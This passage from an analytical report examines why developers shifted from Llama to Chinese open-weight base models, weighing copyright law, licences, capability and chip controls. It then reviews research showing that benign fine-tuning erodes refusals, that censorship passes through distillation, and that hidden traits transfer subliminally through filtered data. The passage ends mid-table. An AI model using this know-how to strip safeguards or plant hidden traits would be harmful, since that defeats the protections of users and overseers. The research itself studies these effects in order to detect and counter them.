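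Much of Qwen's popularity comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for publication date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers that used only one model family and had a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Among those with no visible link to China, 9.2 per cent did, and 18.5 per cent used an open-weight model from elsewhere. Hugging Face's spring report describes a similar pattern, with people on its platform mostly using models from their own region. Some of the worldwide shift to Chinese base models may therefore reflect growth in the number of Chinese developers, with less change in what everyone else uses.

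Adoption outside China has still grown quickly, from 0.3 per cent in 2023 to 9.2 per cent. But the estimates are rough. Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40 per cent of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026. Papers also appear months after the work, and many of their authors ran or tested a model without building on it.

### Larger models and the Relative Adoption Metric

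Small models account for most of every download total, so the totals don't show how well American developers do in the larger sizes. Lambert and Brand list the most downloaded models in seven size classes as of 23 May 2026, and American models lead in four.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Developer | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Alibaba | 206.8 million |
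| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Meta | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 24.8 million |

The ranking somewhat favors Meta because its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, have had longer to collect downloads, and because Qwen's users are spread over many versions. OpenAI's two models came out only in August 2025, so age doesn't explain their position.

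To compare models of different sizes and ages more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads that model m has collected t days after its release. C₁₀, the cutoff, is the number of downloads that the tenth-ranked model in m's size class, b, had at the same age. The cutoff is based on the tenth-ranked model because one extremely popular model can distort an average. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the cutoff.

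Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release. The cutoff for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age was 500,000, so its score is 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 2.7 million downloads at the same age but scored 13.1, because the cutoff in its class was only about 206,000. After 180 days it had 21.5 million downloads and a score of 20.3.

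Nvidia's Nemotron Super, another American model in that class, scored 14.9 at 30 days, about twice the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. Two large Chinese models that attracted a lot of attention, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, stayed below 1 for at least 90 days.

gpt-oss-120b's score of 20 means that it did very well against a small field, in which the next most popular model had 6.1 million downloads in total. It does not show that the model is more widely used than Qwen3.5-4B. High scores are not limited to American developers, since Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20.2 at 30 days. Early scores can also miss later success. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, yet Lambert and Brand's list from May credits it with 16 million. Because RAM uses downloads, it does not measure how many people fine-tuned a model.

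Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80 per cent of usage, so a developer who rejects Llama may well move to a closed American service without considering Qwen.

### Products with a disclosed Chinese base

Some companies have said which base model they used. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company chose Kimi after internal tests of coding ability and running efficiency. Cursor then continued pretraining on a large corpus of mostly code and used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, which is far more training than the retailer's engineer would do.

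Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI tools to law firms and has OpenAI as an investor, announced a legal model called Tenet in August 2026. It trained Tenet as a LoRA adapter for Moonshot's Kimi K3, using about 150 Nvidia chips over two months. Harvey also trained a version of GLM-5.2 to extract information from large sets of documents and a version of Qwen3.8-27B to search a law firm's past work.

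TNW's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* claims that Harvey has used a model built on Chinese weights for confidential client work. That seems premature, because Harvey calls the model, Tenet, a research preview and describes production use as a next step.

Public bodies have made similar choices. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. One fourth-generation model is built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and another on Google's Gemma 3. Earlier generations included models built on Llama.

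The AI Wire reports that most American open models released in 2026 with over 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese models. Many of these may be versions repackaged by chip makers, since AMD and Nvidia published more new open models than any other American company and use them to demonstrate their hardware.

The telecoms company AT&T uses open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, for about 40 per cent of its employees' AI queries, according to *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Another 凤凰网 article, *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026), reports that an AT&T vice-president said the company had not yet used any Chinese open-weight model but was assessing some from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

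These cases don't show how common Chinese base models are among companies that have not named theirs, because companies choose whether to disclose. Harvey had a technical achievement to advertise, but a firm that runs Qwen unmodified behind its own interface does not, and a firm with government customers might prefer not to disclose a Chinese base. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, and confirmed the base only after a user found the name in a model identifier. Most products leave no such clue, so the known cases give a minimum count but not a percentage.

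Derivative counts on Hugging Face leave out models whose weights are unpublished, such as Cursor's Composer 2 and Harvey's Tenet. A hobbyist's adapter with six downloads therefore adds more to a base model's derivative share than Composer 2, which professional programmers use every day.

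## Whether legal differences explain the shift to Chinese base models

While developers were moving from Llama to Qwen, American AI companies were fighting dozens of copyright suits at home. Chinese courts had ordered two website operators to pay a few thousand dollars over pictures of Ultraman. American companies have warned their government that this difference in copyright enforcement gives China an advantage. They may be right about the difference, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and several of those fit the timing of the shift better.

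### The argument from damages

OpenAI (2025) set out the argument in a submission to the White House in March 2025. The United States has no statute that clearly protects AI training, and EU law lets copyright owners withdraw their works. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers are unlikely to respect either system and probably have access to the same data. On this argument, American companies face a legal burden that their Chinese rivals avoid, and authors get little protection in return. OpenAI called this "copyright arbitrage" and warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies also lost fair use.

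Hwang and Levine counted more than 40 lawsuits against leading American developers by June 2025 and call them an existential threat. Damages can be ruinous. Even the statutory minimum of $750 per book would have come to $360 million for the roughly 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement. Anthropic could pay that, but a start-up that gives its models away probably could not.

The argument explains why developers choose a particular base model only if models trained on more data attract more users. Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* predicts that Chinese tools with greater access to copyrighted works would be more likely to win global market share, but offers no data. The US Justice Department made a more cautious claim in a September 2026 court filing supporting OpenAI, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). It said that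 compulsory licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright, whether or not it threatened the industry's survival.

Copyright law also gives American companies a reason not to release open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can search it for memorised books, each download may count as a new copy, and the company cannot add an output filter afterwards. If fear of lawsuits kept the best American models closed while Chinese companies released theirs, the law would help explain why developers who want open weights end up using Qwen. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) finds that the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, with rare exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

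### Replies to the argument

Copyright owners reply that AI companies can pay. Copyright Alliance's *Setting the Record Straight About America's Copyright and AI Policy* cites Judge Chhabria, who called Meta's claim that having to license books would halt the technology's development "ridiculous". He noted that Meta expected its AI products to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and said companies with that much at stake would find a way to compensate authors. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, answers that licensing deals cover a tiny fraction of the data that leading models need and will never extend to trillions of tokens.

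Chhabria is more persuasive about Meta's budget and Sag about the practical difficulty of licensing, but both are discussing a requirement that no American court has imposed. The two rulings of June 2025 accepted training as fair use, and Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated copies. OpenAI's warning about losing fair use may prove correct, but the shift to Chinese base models took place while American companies still had fair use, so that loss can't be the explanation.

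Chinese developers are also less safe from American courts than the argument assumes. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company that releases open-weight language models, over its video generator, Hailuo, which produces near-perfect likenesses of their characters. On 22 May 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the company's application for a US trademark was enough, at this stage, to give the court jurisdiction, and that the studios may pursue claims about training as well as output. The studios have not won yet, and collecting damages from a company in Shanghai could be difficult. A Chinese developer that only uploads weights to Hugging Face might have too few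 American connections for a court to hear a case against it.

Chinese developers' legal position is disputed even in China. Hwang and Levine say that DeepSeek's use of Anna's Archive would technically break China's rules on training data. In July 2026 Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued that most AI training in China fails the country's standard for fair use (MLex, *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*, 2026). Chinese companies increasingly claim that it meets the standard.

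### Timing and place

Adoption of European models did not follow changes in legal risk, as it roughly should have if copyright law had driven the shift. The European share of new derivatives peaked in January 2024 because of Mistral, and by the second half of that year Llama had become the usual choice. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Developers could have anticipated those duties, but Mistral's share rose and fell under the same underlying copyright opt-out rule, which EU member states had to adopt by June 2021, before the company was founded in 2023.

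The legal explanation fits American developers even less well. Authors sued Meta in July 2023, yet Llama's share of new derivatives kept growing until August 2024. Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025. Lambert and Brand found that Llama had 37.4 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in January of that year but was no longer among its most-used open models by August. Meta therefore gained users while its legal position was uncertain and lost them as that position improved. A delay between the law and its effects on models doesn't explain this timing, since Meta had already decided to use LibGen in 2023.

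A permissive law on training data is neither enough to produce a leading base model nor necessary for one. Japan has had such a law since 2019 and Singapore since 2021, but neither country has produced a leading base model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen and Gemma. China has produced leading base models without a text and data mining exception.

OpenAI could reply that enforcement matters more than statutes. That is reasonable for China, but Japan has a statute that permits training and no leading court ruling against it, so Japanese developers should have done well too. Perhaps lax copyright law helps only countries that already have large AI companies and plenty of computing power. If so, there are essentially two countries to compare, the United States and China, and they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of copyright.

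Closed and open developers in the United States face the same copyright law. That law evidently doesn't prevent American companies from training excellent models, since their closed models are the best in the world. The extra legal exposure from open weights might still discourage release, but it has not stopped OpenAI, which published gpt-oss in August 2025 while news publishers were suing it, or Nvidia, which kept releasing Nemotron models after authors sued over its earlier models. A company that makes its money by selling access to a model also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

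### Capability, range of sizes and Meta's retreat

Chinese open models became better than American ones at about the time developers shifted to them. Lambert and Brand compared the models using ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. The Chinese lead in quality has been much smaller than the lead in adoption. Lambert and Brand find this unsurprising, because developers tend to pick the best model available and a small advantage can win most of them. A year after V3's release, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above gpt-oss-120b, then the top American open model, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

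The quality of the largest Chinese models cannot fully explain the shift. Qwen's share of derivatives began its sustained rise with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, three months before DeepSeek-V3 was released. Most developers also do not build on the largest models. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

Alibaba serves those developers especially well. Its Qwen3 family includes 66 models, counting variants, and supports 119 languages. Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4 both came out in April 2025, but the smallest Llama 4 model has 109 billion total parameters. The furniture retailer's engineer, who wanted a model with about eight billion, could choose the new Qwen or a Llama from the previous year. Meta has released few models since Llama 4.

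*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the particular model matters. It compares official Llama and Qwen releases of similar size by the number of derivatives each had on a public leaderboard. Llama 3 8B had 287 and Qwen2-7B had 33. Among three-billion-parameter models released a few months later, Qwen2.5 had 207 and Llama 3.2 had 55. The lead switched from Llama to Qwen, although both comparisons involved the same two companies and legal systems. People who enter leaderboards are not typical of all developers, but a national difference in copyright law cannot explain both results.

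Developers choose open models over closed ones mostly because of price. Fitz Nowlan, an executive at the American software company SmartBear, told IT Brew that models such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 were attractive because they cost less, responded faster and didn't leave users dependent on a company that might launch a competing product. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) links growing business interest to the shrinking quality gap between Chinese open models and American closed ones. Llama and gpt-oss are also free to download, so price can favour Qwen over them only if Qwen costs less to run at the same quality.

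### Licence terms

A licence can influence the choice of base model more directly than training-data law, because it sets what developers may do with the weights. In 2025 the licence terms of the main Chinese models became looser, while Meta's stayed restrictive.

| Model | Released | Licence | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Meta's own | Very large companies need permission; names of published derivatives must begin with "Llama" |
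| Qwen2.5-3B | September 2024 | Alibaba's own | Research use only |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Almost none |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Almost none |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | As for Llama 3.1, and no rights for developers in the EU |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit Kimi |
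| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Almost none |
| Preview of next Qwen | August 2026 | Alibaba's own | Alibaba wants to charge its largest commercial users |

Most sizes of Qwen2.5 carried the Apache 2.0 licence, but the three-billion-parameter version had a research-only licence, which allows a rough test of whether licensing affects adoption. By May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand's figures, the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B had 89.4 million downloads. The next smaller and larger Apache-licensed versions, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, had 175 million and 133.8 million. These figures are consistent with the research-only licence putting some developers off, though developers may simply have preferred the other sizes.

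Yet Qwen2.5-3B had more than twice as many downloads as the equivalent Llama 3.2 model, whose licence allowed commercial use. Many people who download models are students and hobbyists with no commercial plans, and others may never read the terms. Meta also requires people to accept its licence and give contact details before downloading a Llama model, which may put off more of them than the terms do. Licences probably matter most to companies with lawyers, whose use shows up least in public download counts.

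According to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), guidance from the American law firm Cooley, the licence is often the first legal question for such companies about an open-weight model, ahead of copyright or regulation. Cooley also finds that developers increasingly write their own terms, so Chinese models may lose some of this advantage. But DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, and Alibaba may now want to charge, for business reasons rather than because of copyright law on training. Meta's exclusion of European developers is the main exception.

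### Chinese industrial policy and American chip controls

The Chinese government has promoted open-source technology for years. Its 2017 AI plan endorsed open source, and its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of datasets and software. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the state has helped mostly by training engineers, funding research and supporting computing infrastructure. They find that DeepSeek succeeded with little if any direct state support, whereas OpenAI describes the company as state-subsidised and state-controlled.

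Policy also doesn't explain the timing well. China was encouraging open source well before Chinese models led the field, and many Chinese developers first built on Llama. Competition seems to have been a more immediate cause. Baidu, whose chief executive had publicly favoured closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after other companies' open models had succeeded. Alibaba can profit from free weights by selling cloud computing to people who run them.

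American export controls may also have contributed to the shift. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Jin and colleagues propose that these controls made open models more valuable in China, because developers who worried about losing access to foreign technology could run and modify such models on their own.

They tested part of this idea on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by counting weekly forks, which are copies of a project that users make in their own accounts. They compared forks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another to remove whatever affected both.

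After the events, forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week among users classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American, a difference of 0.131. Jin and colleagues made the same comparison for other software and subtracted the result, in case Chinese activity had risen across GitHub. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted chips.

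The study's weak point is how it identified forks from China. GitHub's public records do not reliably give a user's country, so Jin and colleagues used the time of day, which GitHub records in UTC. They assigned every fork made up to and including hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. The "Chinese" group therefore covers 18 hours of every day, including the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. The result could reflect growing interest almost anywhere outside the Americas. DeepSeek also released V3 only 24 days after the December 2024 controls, so excitement over that model may account for some of the last increase.

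Forks also measure interest in existing code, whereas the claim is that chip controls led companies to release their weights. Jin and colleagues describe their findings as associations, but they have further evidence that the controls influenced research. After October 2022, Chinese researchers increased their output of papers on compression, cheaper fine-tuning and efficient use of hardware relative to American researchers. Meinhardt and colleagues also connect chip shortages to Chinese developers' use of the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token.

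American chip controls may have made Chinese models cheaper to run, and so more attractive to developers elsewhere. But Mistral released Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, without any such pressure. If the controls did help, American trade law is part of the explanation, rather than copyright law.

### Better models and legal reasons for choosing them

Legal differences could explain the shift in two ways. Lax copyright enforcement may have made Chinese base models better, or made their developers more willing to release them. Developers who build on base models may also choose Chinese ones because of the law. The first explanation could be true even if no developer outside China ever thought about copyright.

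The best evidence for the first claim is DeepSeek's documented use of Anna's Archive. Pirated books may well have improved some Chinese models, but Meta used shadow libraries too, so the books give those models no obvious advantage over Llama. Complying with web opt-outs seems to reduce performance only slightly. Lax enforcement may have saved Chinese companies legal fees and worry, and made them more willing to publish weights, but no one has measured either effect.

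The second claim has less support. Cursor chose Kimi for its coding ability and efficiency, and Nowlan's reasons were also practical. SlashData and Mozilla surveyed developers around the world in May 2026. Among those adding AI features to applications, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with many using both. Of the open-model users, 51 per cent ran them in production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. SlashData highlights difficulties with deployment, scaling and maintenance, not legal risk. But the survey compares open models with closed ones, so it does not show why someone picked Qwen over Llama. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, a survey of more than 700 technology leaders, also covers open source AI as a whole.

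When legal caution affects the choice of model, it often seems to favour American companies. Frank Nagle, an economist who studies open source, told ITPro that closed providers can give customers contractual assurances that do not come with open alternatives. Using a Chinese model also carries political risk. TechTarget reports that in April 2026 two US House committees began investigating the security risks of Chinese AI models, including open-weight ones.

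Jin and colleagues found a possible sign of this caution in American patents, which often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies do mention the Chinese models in their papers. Lawyers may be discouraging companies from building on these models, or only from naming them in legal documents. The second possibility would fit with Cursor not mentioning Kimi at first.

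### A study that could isolate the effect of law

Meta's exclusion of European developers offers a way to test whether a legal restriction changes the choice of base. When Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024, the exclusion from its vision models covered the EU but not the United Kingdom, Norway or Switzerland. A researcher could compare the two groups before and after the release with this equation:

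Y(c, t) = α(c) + γ(t) + β × EU(c) × Post(t) + ε(c, t)

- Y(c, t) is the outcome: of the new vision-model derivatives that developers in country c make in month t, the percentage that start from a Chinese base.
- α(c) is a constant for each country, which absorbs lasting differences such as a long-standing preference for Qwen in one of them.
- γ(t) is a constant for each month, which absorbs anything that affects all the countries equally, such as a new Qwen release.
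- EU(c) equals 1 for EU members and 0 for the comparison countries.
- Post(t) equals 1 from September 2024 onwards and 0 before.
- β is the effect of the exclusion, in percentage points.
- ε(c, t) is the remaining variation that the equation does not explain.

Suppose the Chinese share rose from 20 to 45 per cent in the EU and from 20 to 35 per cent in the comparison countries. The increases are 25 and 15 points, so β is 10. The 15 points common to both groups would reflect better Chinese models and other shared causes, and the extra 10 in the EU would be the estimated effect of the exclusion.

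This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the exclusion. The researcher could check whether the groups moved together before Meta announced the exclusion in July 2024, and leave out the months between the announcement and the release. The small text models in Llama 3.2, which European developers were allowed to use, provide another check. If the Chinese share of text-model derivatives also rose faster in the EU, something other than the exclusion probably contributed. There may also be too few vision derivatives from before September 2024 to establish a trend, and some Europeans will have ignored the licence, which would make β smaller.

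The main obstacle is that public data does not include the country of the person who downloads or adapts a model. Many Hugging Face profiles give no location, and the time of day can't replace it because London and Paris are only one hour apart. Meta asks for a country on its access form, but Alibaba has no such form for Qwen. Hugging Face has reported regional patterns of use, so it presumably holds some location data and could publish monthly totals by country without identifying anyone.

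Even with that data, the study would measure the effect of a licence restriction that Meta blamed on privacy law. The Getty appeal could provide a better test of copyright's effect. If the Court of Appeal decides that a model trained on unlicensed works can be an infringing copy, British developers will face a new risk that developers in Ireland do not. Researchers could then use the same equation, with the United Kingdom as the affected country, to test whether British developers switch to closed services, switch to open models trained on licensed data, or keep using the same models.

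## How behaviour passes from a base model to its derivatives

The furniture retailer's engineer starts with Qwen's weights when she builds her assistant. How much of Qwen's behaviour the assistant keeps depends on how much her training changes those weights, and on whether a given behaviour relies on the ones that change.

### Old weights plus a change

Further training produces weights that equal the old ones plus a change:

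W_new = W₀ + ΔW

The change, ΔW, starts at zero, so a derivative begins as an exact copy of its base and changes only through training on the new examples. In full fine-tuning, every entry of ΔW can vary. With a LoRA adapter, which the engineer would probably use, ΔW is the product BA of two thin matrices, multiplied by a constant.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and used GPT-3 to show how much it saves. For one of GPT-3's 12,288 × 12,288 weight matrices, a rank-4 adapter has 98,304 numbers (2 × 4 × 12,288), one for every 1,536 in the matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer. The file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes because it held only the adapters, and the rest of the derivative is the unchanged base model.

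The thin matrices also limit what the adapter can respond to. The adapted layer turns an input x, a list of 12,288 numbers, into W₀x + BAx. At rank 4, Ax has only four numbers, so the adapter can respond to only four independent features of the input. If all four numbers are zero, the layer's output is the same as it would be without the adapter. Behaviour can still change a lot, because a model has many adapted layers and a behaviour that depends on one feature can flip when that feature changes.

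The argument from small changes also weakens with more training, and the weight change ΔW may be large in a heavily retrained derivative such as Cursor's Composer 2.

### What fine-tuning preserves and what it erodes

Training adjusts weights to reduce errors on the examples it uses. Transcripts about late sofa deliveries contain no corrections on chemistry or Chinese history, so training on them doesn't push the model to change what Qwen learned about either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) bases a detection method on this logic. The method trains a clean model to imitate a suspect one on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model picks up the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its behaviour on subjects missing from the prompts, so the two still differ there. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning should preserve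 any disposition that the new data don't involve, though the paper's experiments don't test this directly.

Refusals are the main exception. The retailer's assistant may comply with requests for malware that Qwen would refuse, even though the retailer's transcripts contain no such requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, then Meta's current assistant model, on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, it rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent.

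*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that far less training can be enough. After training on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost every harmful request gave unsafe answers to up to 85.7 per cent of them. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell by only about 10 per cent. The 85.7 per cent figure is the worst result across several models and datasets, and it is not directly comparable with Qi's because the scoring differs. But both studies found that data nobody would think to screen out did substantial damage to safety.

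Adapters seem to do less harm, at least on average. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several adapter methods on four model families and found that safety could fall, hold steady or improve. Only Google's Gemma showed a significant average decline, while Llama was the most robust and Qwen's results were mixed. A developer therefore can't infer the effect on one base from tests on another. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA reduced the early collapse, but this benefit shrank as the amount of training data grew.

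A single test of the derivative may not be conclusive either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints from two base models. Their safety scores shifted, often substantially, when the only change was to the random seed used in training or the randomness of the model's answers.

Most of this evidence comes from derivatives that researchers made themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) instead started from about 2,700 real derivatives on Hugging Face of four small models, including Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The researchers chose from the best-documented derivatives, mostly taking three or four per base model. The sample covers a realistic variety of methods and purposes, but it is too small and unusually well documented to show how often ordinary derivatives lose their refusals.

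### How a model represents refusals

As a model processes a request, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these activations, and that a concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie along its direction. Guo and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that refusal depends on a small number of directions, layers and neurons.

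They propose that pretraining already teaches a model to recognise harmful content, and that post-training mainly connects this recognition to a refusal. They measured how much the model's answers change when its weights are changed slightly in different directions, and found that this sensitivity was concentrated in fewer directions for refusals than for science answers. The most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 per cent of the sensitivity for refusals, but only 27 per cent for science answers. A small change in the wrong direction can therefore disrupt refusals while leaving most knowledge intact.

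To see what fine-tuning had done, they translated the activations after each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. They then calculated a margin for each layer:

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

Before the extra training, the score for refusal words rose above the score for compliance words near the output, and the model refused. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. The fine-tuned model still carried the refusal signal, but a stronger tendency to answer overrode it. Copying activations from one version of the model into the other confirmed that the final layer mattered most.

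This helps explain why harmless data can weaken refusals. Every example in a customer-service dataset shows the model answering, which presumably strengthens compliance in general. Guo and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a few unusual examples conflict directly with the model's safety training. Randomly chosen examples, the most conflicting examples and the least conflicting ones all did similar damage, so removing the outliers would not have prevented it.

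If the signal survives, developers should be able to restore refusals with little extra training, and Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples are enough. Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 examples cut the rate of worst-rated answers from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, still well above the original model's 5.5 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better.

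*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several other explanations for the loss of refusals. One, called elasticity, is that a model tends to spring back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data than post-training. If so, a derivative is less likely to lose what its base learned in pretraining than the behaviour its developer added later. These experiments concern requests that most developers would want a model to refuse, so the findings may not apply to refusals on political subjects.

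### What a student learns from a teacher's examples

The simplest way for a distilled model to acquire one of its teacher's traits is for the teacher's examples to display that trait.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested whether the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 passed to models trained on its output. They collected 10,030 prompts on politically sensitive subjects that R1 either refused or answered with a stock official statement. They gave them to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. These models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the prompts. They had learned R1's style of reasoning without most of its censorship, probably because few of the samples contained any.

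Naseh and colleagues next added censored answers about Taiwan to a distillation set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model on it. With 10 censored answers in the set, the model censored its responses to 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5 per cent. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so an ordinary capability test would have missed the change. Some of the censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects.

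### Subliminal learning

A developer could search for answers like those and delete them. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this may not be enough, in work that *Nature* published the following year. They called the effect subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design:

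1. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a favourite animal or a tendency towards harmful behaviour, either by fine-tuning it or by instructing it.
2. They had the teacher produce unrelated material: sequences of numbers, computer code or worked reasoning.
3. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned a student on what remained.
5. They fine-tuned a control student on the same kind of material from a model without the trait, and asked both students neutral questions.

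Student models tended to acquire the teacher's trait when they shared its base model. Transfer between models with different bases mostly failed, except where the two models already behaved very similarly.

van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment on open-weight models and extended it to people. In the most striking case, they told a Qwen2.5-7B teacher to love Donald Trump and had it generate numbers. A student trained on those numbers named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. When they trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, it did barely better than chance.

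The effect was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, however, and almost absent in Mistral's small Ministral model. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, offer one reason why results look erratic. They measured 30 possible answers at once and found that in 75 per cent of cases another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could make its student favour green, which a test for emerald alone would miss.

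Useful skills can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy and then answered general instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base from about 27 to 44 per cent, and to 59.8 per cent with a different adapter. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve.

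### Why a shared base helps

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose training gave the teacher its trait by changing the base weights W₀ by a small amount Δ. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of the rates at which the outputs change with each weight. A student that also starts from W₀ takes one training step towards the teacher's outputs. If training minimises squared error, the step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is:

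Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different base, because its J is different and its weights don't correspond one by one to the teacher's. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't show that the trait will become visible. It also doesn't directly cover teachers that get their trait from an instruction, since their weights never change.

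*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that, in that case, the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction and the student learns to reproduce the shift. The researchers could predict which traits would transfer by adding the same shift directly to a model. They found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and Ai2's OLMo in either direction.

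More recent work shows that a shared base is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences from teachers that shared some, all or none of their starting weights and pretraining. They counted the students that chose the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control did, then measured how much those students had gained. The results for Pythia, a family of small research models, show how much a shared base helps:

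| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
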